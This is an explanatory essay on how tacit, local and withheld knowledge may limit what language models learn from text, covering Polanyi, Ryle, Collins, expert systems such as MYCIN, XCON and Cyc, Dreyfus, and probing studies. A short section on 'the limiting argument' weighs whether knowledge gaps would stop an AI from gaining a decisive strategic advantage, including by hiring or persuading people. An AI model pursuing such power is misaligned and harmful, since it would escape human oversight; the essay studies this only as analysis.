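# Tacit, local and unwritten knowledge as limits on what AI learns from text

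## What knowledge is missing from text, and why would it matter?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. A manual can name the parts, give the right saddle height and advise the beginner to look ahead and keep pedalling, but a reader could memorise all of it and still fall off within a few metres. Someone who has ridden for years knows something that this reader does not, but would struggle to write it down. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, consists of words, numbers or diagrams that anyone can copy without help from the person who first worked them out.

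Philosophers and sociologists began studying unwritten knowledge to understand skilled work and the practice of science. It now also comes up in debates about artificial intelligence, because language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in large part from writing. They have read more than any person could, but if much useful knowledge was never written down anywhere they could read it, they may still lack it. Some people expect this to permanently limit what such an AI can do. Others expect only a delay, or think that other ways of learning will fill the gap.

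### Knowing how, and being able to say how

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name. Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell". He had set out the reasoning in an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which observes that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or quite a wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the road and to where he is going, while relying on many small muscular adjustments that he knows only through what they achieve together. If he turns his attention to the adjustments themselves, he spoils the performance, much as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.

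Polanyi found that tacit knowledge has the same structure in recognition as in manual skill. People recognise a friend's face at a glance, though any description they gave would fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time assembled likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but still used the result as only one clue among others. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but have to learn to recognise it at the bedside.

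Some of Polanyi's evidence supports only a modest version of his claim. He cited experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock, but picked out the wrong syllables when questioned. This shows that people can learn a distinction they cannot report, but the experimenters knew which syllables they had chosen and could have written them down. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can likewise identify some of the acts that make up a skill. He denied that such an analysis is ever complete, because the learner must still discover the knack of combining those acts, which no instruction can supply.

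In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and argued that no number of facts amounts to a skill. He imagined a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position in front of him. Giving him another maxim about when to use the others would not solve the problem, since he would have to apply that one well too, and so on without end.

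Some later philosophers disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that an instructor can point at a swimmer and truly tell a pupil that he could swim like that, and the pupil will then know the fact but still be unable to swim. Defenders reply that the pupil has to grasp the fact in a practical form, a notion critics find obscure. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations the system can already carry out. If she is right, whether a text is enough depends a good deal on the reader. A cook can follow "Fold in the egg whites," but a small child can't. Neither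 camp thinks that reciting a sentence is enough. Ryle held that know-how shows in what someone does, so by his standard the way to find out whether a machine has it is to give it the task.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins came to think that Polanyi's term covered three different kinds of knowledge, which he named relational, somatic and collective in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

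Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not, because of their relationships with one another. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason", since someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. An experienced cyclist may forget to mention that balancing is harder at walking pace, because it stopped troubling him years ago. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body and senses, such as the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people learn it by living or working in that group. Collins's example is the rules of a language. Cycling through a city also takes some collective knowledge, such as knowing when a driver's pause at a junction is an invitation to go.

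Collins considers collective knowledge the hardest of these to spell out, though most people would probably guess bodily skill. He holds that somebody could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can do so for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". In his example of the master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable comes from the society that eats the bread. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, Taber (2013) highlights Collins's image of the individual as a parasite on what society knows. Collins allows that some genius could explain social life scientifically tomorrow, so his ranking is a judgement about present science, and he offers no proof that the barrier is permanent.

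The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them, which makes evidence hard to interpret. A novice may fail at a procedure because they lack manual skill or because nobody mentioned a detail, and the failure may look the same either way.

In debates about AI and biology, people use the term even more broadly. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that it covers everything from handling a pipette to the tricks behind an esoteric protocol. They and their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio prefer to grade skills by how long they take to learn. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they estimate that basic manual techniques in a wet lab (where people handle chemicals, cells or other biological material) take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. They estimate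 that learning to diagnose failures that no document covers takes years. The distinction seems sound whatever the exact figures, since a skill can be impossible to write down and still quick to learn.

### Why knowledge stays out of text

Collins's classification deals with how knowledge passes between people. For AI that learns from text, it is more useful to ask why the text lacks that knowledge. There are four main reasons, and they need different remedies.

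Some knowledge cannot be put into words, at least by the person who has it, such as how to balance on a bicycle or what a familiar face looks like. More writing will not help much with this. The learner needs practice, which for a machine means sensors and something to move, unless it can reach the same result in another way.

Other knowledge could easily be put into words, but nobody has done so. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) deliberately counts this as tacit too. He lists five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists on laboratory visits, including a habit whose importance neither host nor guest has noticed. The remedy is codification, which means turning knowledge into a form that people can store and copy. Someone has to ask the right question, or watch the work and record it. A model might also recover such knowledge from a trace, which is a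 pattern that the knowledge has left in records that do not state it.

Local knowledge consists of facts about a particular place, moment or person, such as which supplier has stock this morning or which machine has started to make an odd noise. The people on the spot can and often do state these facts easily, but the facts are spread among thousands of people and go out of date before anyone would think of publishing them. The economist Friedrich Hayek built an account of markets on this point. Even a new model starts out some months behind. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of June, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it is dated 1 September. To learn local facts, a model needs a live connection to the place, or to someone in it, rather than a better textbook.

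Withheld knowledge already exists in writing, or easily could, but its owners keep it private, secret or unpublished. Examples include weapon designs, internal company documents, and failed experiments that nobody wrote up for a journal. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company's web crawler is not designed to get around paywalls or enter password-protected pages. Anthropic also keeps its crawler out of pages that require a sign-in. A model could learn from withheld documents as it does from any others if it had access, which someone could provide by buying or stealing them. Sometimes a capable outsider can also work out the contents independently.

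Knowledge of a single process can be missing from text for several of these reasons at once. If a factory depends on both an operator's touch and a secret recipe, someone who buys the recipe will still lack the operator's skill.

### What feeds a language model besides text

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers show the model a stretch of writing, have it guess the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjust its internal numbers slightly so that the correct token becomes more likely. Doing this over trillions of tokens gives the model wide factual and conceptual knowledge from text. In post-training, developers show the model good answers, reward it for answers that human judges prefer, and set it tasks such as programming problems, strengthening whatever led to a success. This learning from success and failure, called reinforcement learning, is a form of practice that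 can teach a model methods no document contained. The International AI Safety Report finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Training data now also includes much more than text. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It added synthetic data from earlier models, conversations from users whose settings allow it, and examples of office work that it created with experienced professionals. The audio and video figures somewhat overstate how much the model learned from sound and film directly, because part of that material went in as transcripts, captions or other descriptions. A film of someone riding a bicycle may have contributed little more than its narration. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also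 lists audio and video among the training data, while Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists only text and images. Such summaries are a rough guide at best, since researchers on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project evaluated 80 of them and found problems of vagueness and incompleteness.

A deployed model can also use tools. GPT-6 Astra can browse the web and operate a computer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. It can therefore look up facts missing from its training.

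### The limiting argument

The argument that missing knowledge limits the power of AI has four steps.

1. Decisive achievements need certain tacit, local or withheld knowledge.
2. That knowledge is not in the text on which models train.
3. A model has no other way to get it.
4. So breadth from text does not suffice for decisive achievements.

The most extreme achievement in question is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals together. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a position that would let the holder achieve complete world domination. The requirements depend on the circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Such an advantage may also require much more than the power to threaten destruction. A gap in an AI's knowledge could therefore keep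 it from dominating the world but still leave it able to do terrible harm, so step 1 needs a separate answer for each achievement.

In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, the philosopher Barry Smith (2024) defends a strong version of the argument. He takes from Polanyi the idea that science rests on skill and judgement which scientists pass on by personal contact and cannot fully turn into rules. He concludes that this will defeat the AI models being built to advance research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which counts against so broad a conclusion. But mathematics requires little manual skill, and Smith could still be right about laboratory science. His reasoning also depends heavily on step 3. He aims it at models that rest on a purely "discursive" conception of knowledge, and it is debatable how well that describes a system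 that practises tasks and learns from images.

The evidence on step 1 comes mostly from the history of weapons programmes, laboratories and firms that had the documents but lacked the know-how, and it concerns whether they failed or only took longer to succeed. For step 2, researchers can compare what experts do with what they have written, estimate how much writing is private, and test whether models can infer from traces what no text states.

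Trials with AI bear on steps 2 and 3 together. If novices in a wet lab do substantially better with AI than with the internet or other ordinary resources, a difference called uplift, then either the text held more of the know-how than step 2 allows or the model acquired some of it in another way. Work on robots and on recordings of people at their jobs tests step 3 more directly. Evidence on whether an AI can hire or persuade people who already have the knowledge would do so too, because the AI may not need a skill itself if someone else can use it on the AI's behalf.

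Step 4 follows if the other three hold, but it covers only what models can learn by reading. Step 3 could also stop being true within a few years as new models appear, and the argument would then show a delay rather than a permanent limit.

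## Why could early AI not get expertise out of experts?

From the mid-1960s to the end of the 1980s, many AI researchers tried to capture unwritten knowledge in the most direct way, by asking people what they knew and writing it down. They called the resulting programs expert systems. The main parts of an expert system were a knowledge base, which held what specialists knew about a narrow subject, usually as if-then rules, and an inference engine, which worked out which rules applied to a case and what followed from them. A programmer known as a knowledge engineer filled the knowledge base by interviewing a specialist, turning the answers into rules, testing the rules on sample cases and asking the specialist about the mistakes.

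These projects are a good test of how much expertise people can put into words. The interviewers had good reason to keep asking, since a human pupil might fill in what an expert left out but a computer could not.

### MYCIN

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) prints some of its rules in English translation. RULE037 applies when nobody yet knows for certain what an organism is, but it is known to be gram-negative (a standard laboratory stain leaves it pink), rod-shaped and aerobic (it grows in oxygen). MYCIN then concludes, with a certainty factor of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

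A certainty factor is a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true) that expresses a specialist's judgement of how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts a conclusion. MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by that of its least certain condition. If the rule's factor was 0.8, the laboratory was 0.7 sure of the stain and the other conditions were definite, the conclusion's factor was 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a second rule then supported the same family with a factor of 0.5, MYCIN added half of the difference between 0.56 and 1, which gives 0.56 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.78.

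The inference engine worked backwards from the question it had to settle. To classify an organism, it looked up every rule that could establish the class and checked those rules' conditions, using other rules where it could and otherwise asking the doctor. The original version had 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician unfamiliar with its methods had picked from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was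 a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, the best of them scored 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable infection, while two of the faculty specialists each failed once.

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, so the trial is better evidence that it matched the Stanford specialists than that it beat them. The raters also disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Even if specialists could have explained their decisions perfectly, an interviewer would not have found a single expert opinion to record.

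Every case reached MYCIN as a written summary. Someone had already examined the patient, noticed the rash, looked down the microscope and decided what to record. The trial shows that a few hundred rules could do the reasoning part of a specialist's job once people with trained senses had described the patient in writing. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising doctors would accept the program, and it never went into routine use.

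### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large American computer maker, let customers choose the parts in their machines. Its VAX-11/780 supported about 400 components in 1978, so for nearly every order DEC had to work out afresh which parts were missing and where each one fitted. DEC had tried several times to automate this work and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built an expert system for it, which he called R1 and DEC called XCON.

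McDermott learned enough from an engineer's explanations and two manuals to build a prototype of about 250 rules that could configure simple orders. He guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed. DEC's specialists then reviewed its output and discussed each error with him, and five months later it had about 750 rules. McDermott recounted in *The Formative Years* that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The specialists apparently could supply this knowledge only when they saw the program go wrong. On two subtasks they swore that they had told him everything relevant, but they had not.

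In late 1979 DEC ran the program on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The program then performed disappointingly in the factories, where staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders between May and December 1980. Some of these reports came from bad input data or from confusion by the person reporting. One complaint that surprised McDermott was that the program added missing parts to incomplete orders. This was a main reason for building it, but the factories assembled whatever they could and contacted the customer about the rest. Anyone on the factory floor could have told him this in a sentence. It is an example of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, and it came out only because the program interfered with people's work.

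XCON still paid for itself, if Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* is right that it saved DEC $25 million a year, but it needed a lot of maintenance. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account from DEC, judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's staff needed about a year, and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the program themselves. The company later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Even written rules, then, seem to have needed people who had learned to work with them alongside others.

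The facts also kept changing, because DEC kept bringing out new products. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed every year. XCON may have had 6,000 rules at the time, so if the rules changed at the same rate, DEC had to rewrite about 2,400 to 3,000 of them a year. It eventually designed a new programming language to make this easier. All of this local knowledge could be put into words, but what was written down went out of date as the products changed.

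### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to found the field, described the knowledge engineer's work as an art. He came to see the slow transfer of knowledge from specialist to program as the field's main constraint, which researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Faster computers did little to relieve it, because the time went into interviews and corrections.

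*Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* (Stefik and Conway, 1982) sets out the assumptions behind the usual method: that the knowledge exists, that one can find an expert who has it, and that the expert can articulate it. The first two can fail for ordinary reasons. The textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* points out that many tasks have no human expert to interview.

The third assumption fails because experts often sincerely state rules that they do not follow. When people explain how they reached a conclusion, they tend to justify it instead, and the justification depends on who is asking and about which case. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by to judge four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but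 nobody volunteered its position as a reason. Shoppers are not specialists, and doctors have had much more practice at giving reasons, but the experiment shows that a confident explanation, of the kind a knowledge engineer would have written down, can miss what drove the choice.

The number of rules grows because a stated rule covers the typical case, and part of expertise is knowing when to ignore it. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck described an expert who agrees with the engineer's rule and then starts to remember exceptions, until knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases". Someone also has to check each exception against the existing rules. Partly for this reason, McDermott's group rewrote XCON and cut it from 750 rules to about 500, but new demands and gaps found later brought it back up to about 850 within months.

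Expert systems could fail absurdly at the edges of their subject. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain that programs which reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for large problems, so practical systems relied mostly on ready-made tactics that experts had articulated. When a case fell outside those tactics, the program had no more basic knowledge to reason from. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave an example in 1984. If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the gut, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration well before the course ended. Shortliffe himself had recognized the general problem, calling it "a dubious assumption" that MYCIN's 65 clinical parameters covered everything relevant about a patient.

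### Cyc

Douglas Lenat concluded that expert systems failed on problems just outside their specialty because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started a project called Cyc in Austin, Texas, to write common sense down. His staff entered statements too obvious for any encyclopaedia, such as that people stop buying things once they die. They wrote these in a logical language so that the program could draw inferences from them. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

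In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Cyc did find some uses, such as helping medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic search patient data. When the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994, a search for pictures of someone relaxing found one of three men holding surfboards. That match takes some common sense, but Cyc could not answer many of his questions about everyday knowledge. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would come to learn mainly by reading instead of by manual entry, but it never did. His company kept most of the knowledge base private, so outsiders could test little of it.

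Cyc, the largest attempt to codify common sense by hand, didn't produce a program with general understanding. Almost every entry was easy to state, but there were millions of them, and it was hard to work out which few mattered in a given situation. Cyc is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that common sense cannot be put into words.

### Dreyfus's objections

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted this kind of trouble before most expert systems existed. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired him in the 1960s to assess the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), he concluded that their programs could solve specific problems but gave no evidence of insight into intelligence itself.

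In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) identified three human abilities that he thought early AI programs systematically left out. Fringe consciousness is a vague awareness of things outside the focus of attention, which lets a chess player sense that one side of the board deserves a closer look. Essence/accident discrimination is the ability to pick out the features of a problem that matter. Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to understand a sentence well enough in context without first ruling out every other reading. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that programmers could handle only the two that don't require these abilities, such as rote association and simple formal games. Chess and translation belonged to the other two types, where he expected progress to await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the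 only existing prototype.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus developed the point about relevance into a general argument. Someone betting on a horse race normally considers the horse's age, its past form and the jockey. Occasionally the result depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a quarrel the jockey just had with the owner. A person who hears about the quarrel sees that it matters, but a programmer cannot list all such facts in advance. A rule for selecting the relevant ones would lead to the same regress as the maxims of Ryle's chess pupil.

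Dreyfus thought people escape the regress because they have bodies and needs and have grown up in a shared way of life. They do not store this background as facts. Understanding a chair, for instance, is partly knowing how to sit down, which comes from having knees that bend the right way and from getting tired. On this view, the beliefs that Lenat's staff typed in were a poor substitute for such skills.

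With his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, Dreyfus turned the argument into an account of how people learn. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages, often using the example of driving. A novice follows rules that can be applied without experience, such as changing gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues that are hard to define, like the sound of the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and decides what to pay attention to in order to reach it. A proficient driver feels that she is taking a wet bend too fast but still has to decide what to do, while an expert eases off the accelerator without deciding to. If this is right, an expert who has to state his rules will go back to the ones he learned as a novice, and the knowledge engineer will get genuine rules that the expert no longer uses.

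That explains the bottleneck fairly well, though there is little evidence for the stages themselves. One of the brothers' demonstrations tested a single player, the chess master Julio Kaplan, who held his own at very fast chess against a strong opponent while adding up numbers read aloud to him at about one a second. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters blunder more often in rapid games than in slow ones, so deliberate calculation seems to help even the best players.

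### What became of the predictions

AI researchers mostly reacted to Dreyfus with hostility. In a 1968 draft, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert accused him of reviving an "old game of generating curious arguments" about AI and set out his supposed fallacies one by one. By then Mac Hack, an MIT chess program, had beaten Dreyfus.

Alan Turing had already given a better reply in 1950, when he distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light, while laws of behaviour describe what a body or machine does. Nobody can write a complete set of rules of conduct for a human life, but laws could still govern the person's behaviour, and a machine could still reproduce it. Dreyfus accepted that a computer might in principle simulate a brain at the physical level, but he disputed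 the idea that intelligence at the level of everyday tasks consists of following rules that someone could state.

Dreyfus was largely right about programs built from stated rules, which stalled on language, vision and ordinary understanding, roughly where he said they would. His forecasts about what machines would be unable to achieve have been much less accurate. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second, with nothing resembling fringe consciousness. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, reviewed the four fields in which Dreyfus had seen stagnation (games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition) and judged that neural networks now outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. GPT-6 Astra has since helped to solve open problems in mathematics, which makes even that exception doubtful.

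Neural networks are programs that adjust a large number of internal connections until their outputs improve. They run on ordinary digital computers, but they are closer than expert systems to the brain-like machine Dreyfus said AI would have to wait for. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988) contrasted this school of AI, which took learning as its model of intelligence, with the school that took problem solving. They had more sympathy for the networks, but believed that a network would have to have human needs and a humanlike body to generalise as people do. Dreyfus remained doubtful in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). The brothers were wrong about language, at least, since models without bodies or human needs translate well and cope with ambiguous instructions every day.

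### Polanyi's paradox and learning from examples

In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the old difficulty that people cannot program a computer to do a task they understand only tacitly, because they cannot state the procedure. He used it to explain why computers had taken over much bookkeeping and repetitive factory work, for which someone could write out the steps, while jobs that depended on persuasion, creativity or moving about in untidy places had proved harder to automate.

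Autor saw two ways round the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the tacit skill is unnecessary, as when a warehouse brings its shelves to the workers along marked routes, or they can let the machine learn from examples. In Autor's chair illustration, a programmer who defines a chair by its legs, seat and back will miss some chairs and include some tables. A learning system instead works from many labelled pictures, correcting itself after wrong guesses much as a language model does in pretraining. The people who label the pictures need only recognise a chair, even if they can't say how they do it. In 2012 a neural network trained this way cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest from about 26% to 15%.

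Some systems do not need examples from experts. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, using only the rules and the result of each game. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go is a special case, however, because its rules are exact and a computer can easily score millions of games. A trainee doctor's mistakes, by contrast, do more harm and take longer to come to light.

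So the first part of the critique still applies in a changed form. Machine learning removed the need for experts to state their rules, and the main limit became the supply of examples. The knowledge also stays tacit in a sense, because a trained network stores it as millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read the rules off them. That hardly matters to someone who only wants the task done, but it makes the system harder to check than MYCIN, whose rules a doctor could inspect.

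Autor reported that researchers disagreed about how far machine learning would go. Some expected more data and computing power to bring machines up to human performance, while others suspected that machines would get things right on average but miss the most important exceptions. Smith goes much further than the second group, arguing that complex systems, including every conversation, can never yield data that represent their future behaviour, so a model trained on such data must fail. The fluency of current chatbots seems to conflict with his example of conversation. His argument is stronger where records of a skill are scarce or leave out what the expert saw and felt, as the summaries in the MYCIN trial did. For a language model, then, whether experts can explain themselves matters less than whether their writing contains enough examples of what they do.

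## Can a model learn from text what no text states?

Native English speakers say "a big red ball", not "a red big ball". Most never had a lesson on adjective order, and few could state the rule they follow. A language model uses the same order. It may have encountered the rule in a grammar book, but it did not need to, because it could learn the order from sentences that follow the rule.

Text can hold knowledge without stating it. Grammar, for example, mostly shows up in how people write about other things, and linguists still have no complete description of any language. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article on the use of AI in business strategy, treats mastery of such hidden patterns as the main strength of language models. One of its examples is that a model treats "the dog ate the steak" and "the steak was eaten by the dog" as roughly equivalent. A model can learn this without being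 told, because people use the two sentences in much the same way.

Some of what speakers know leaves hardly any trace in text. Smith points out that English has two "th" sounds, one in "this" and one in "thing", and that speakers choose correctly between them without noticing that there are two. English spelling uses the same letters for both, so a model could be trained on every novel in the language and learn very little about the difference. It would need a pronouncing dictionary, a phonetics textbook or recordings. Adjective order is about as tacit for speakers, but it is visible in ordinary text.

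### Why prediction rewards finding what shaped the text

During pretraining, a model receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits for each token, where p is the probability it gave the correct token. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. Training adjusts the model to lower the total penalty, so it favours anything that improves the predictions, including knowledge of causes that the text never mentions.

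Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude, for instance, so cooks in Denver boil their eggs for longer than cooks in Boston. Suppose a large collection of recipes never mentions altitude. A model that learns to expect longer times in recipes from Denver will make smaller prediction errors than one that has learned only the average time. A model that learns the general relation between altitude and cooking time will also do well on recipes from mountain towns that rarely appear in the collection. But training rewards only accurate prediction, so if a crude rule of thumb works almost as well on the recipes at hand, the model may never learn the general relation.

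In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether models find such hidden causes. They used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. They trained a small language model only on lists of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", without telling it the rules or even that there was a board. It learned to propose legal moves almost without error. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe got about 2% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when applied to an untrained network.

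A probe can find information that a model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the model's internal activity to match a board with one disc flipped, and the model switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that the model stored the board in a simpler form than Li's group had thought. It recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

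Results were more mixed on a less tidy subject. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave valid directions, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by those directions, it contained streets that could not exist. Closing 1% of the real streets cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. A model can evidently predict text very well with a faulty picture of what produced it, and the fault may not show until conditions change.

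Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board. Most unwritten knowledge leaves a much fainter trace.

### A limit on what text can teach

Information theory sets a ceiling on what a model can recover in this way. Let K be a piece of knowledge, T the text that it helped to shape, and M the model after training. If K can affect the model only through the text, then

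I(K;M) ≤ I(K;T)

The right-hand side, called the mutual information of K and T, is the average number of bits by which seeing the text reduces uncertainty about K. The left-hand side is the same quantity with the trained model in place of the text. The inequality, known as the data processing inequality, means that a model that learns only from a text cannot hold more information about K than the text does, however large the model is and however long it trains.

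Suppose a laboratory instrument has a dial with eight positions, only one of which gives good results. The staff know which one, but nobody has written it down. An outsider who thinks all eight equally likely is missing log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The outsider then finds a maintenance log showing that the instrument blows a fuse at positions 7 and 8, and an invoice for a filter that the staff use every day and that fits only at position 3 or above. That leaves four positions, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the documents have supplied 1 bit. They can't supply the other two, so someone has to look at the dial, ask the staff, or experiment. If each trial shows whether the setting is too high or too low, two trials are enough. If a trial shows only success or failure, it may take three. The missing bits are a much more serious obstacle if each trial takes a year or wrecks the equipment than if it takes a minute.

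Reasoning creates no new information about the dial, but it can extract more of what scattered documents jointly imply. The log and the invoice each provide only about 0.4 bits alone, but together they provide 1. Someone who never connects them misses the additional information. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a real example in 1986. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that blood is often too viscous in Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that cuts off circulation to the fingers in the cold. Hardly anyone had read both sets of papers, and none of the papers suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil. Swanson suggested it, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support. A model trained on both literatures is well placed to make such connections, but testing them still requires a trial.

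The inequality is certain, but it doesn't give the size of the limit on what a model can learn from text. That depends on how much the world's writing reveals about the subject, which nobody can measure in general. The inequality also assumes that text is the model's only source, but images, corrections from experts, experimental results and web searches during a task all add information. It therefore supports the second step of the limiting argument for some kinds of knowledge, but has no bearing on the third, that a model has no other way to learn.

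### Knowledge that people talk about first

Sometimes text contains little of what people know because they have so far only talked about it. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that this is normal at the frontier of research. Collins is the sociologist who divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, and Simon Thorne is a computer scientist.

Collins and Thorne's main example is a paper attacking the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors, which Collins sent to a few physicists who worked in the field. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists called it "professionally done", but they recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little in science, and the journal's contributors mostly cited each other. Something about the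 style was also wrong, and the paper was a typical attack on relativity, of a kind physicists had stopped arguing about. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of these judgements as tacit. They think physicists learn to make them through years of conversation in small groups of specialists, and language models take no part in those conversations.

The example is less damaging to language models than it first appears, because the physicists put most of their reasons into words once Collins asked. A model that can search the literature could also check several of those reasons by looking up an author's record or who cites whom. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, but they object that a filter based on such statistics would reject every radical idea, whereas physicists know that an outsider is occasionally right. The worry is fair, but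 these physicists also rejected the paper without studying it, and one admitted the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne did not ask a model to judge the paper, so the comparison remains untested.

Collins and Thorne draw the growth of knowledge as a movement from left to right across a page. New ideas start on the left, where people discuss them in person and write almost nothing down. Most are abandoned there. Those that survive criticism gradually move into email, preprints and journals, until a consensus forms and textbooks repeat it. According to Collins and Thorne, a model is reliable towards the right and weak on the left, where there is little for it to read. They think models could soon learn from speech as well, but that a haphazard supply of conversation would not be enough. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and says he still lacked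 the general training in physics needed to judge papers as the physicists do.

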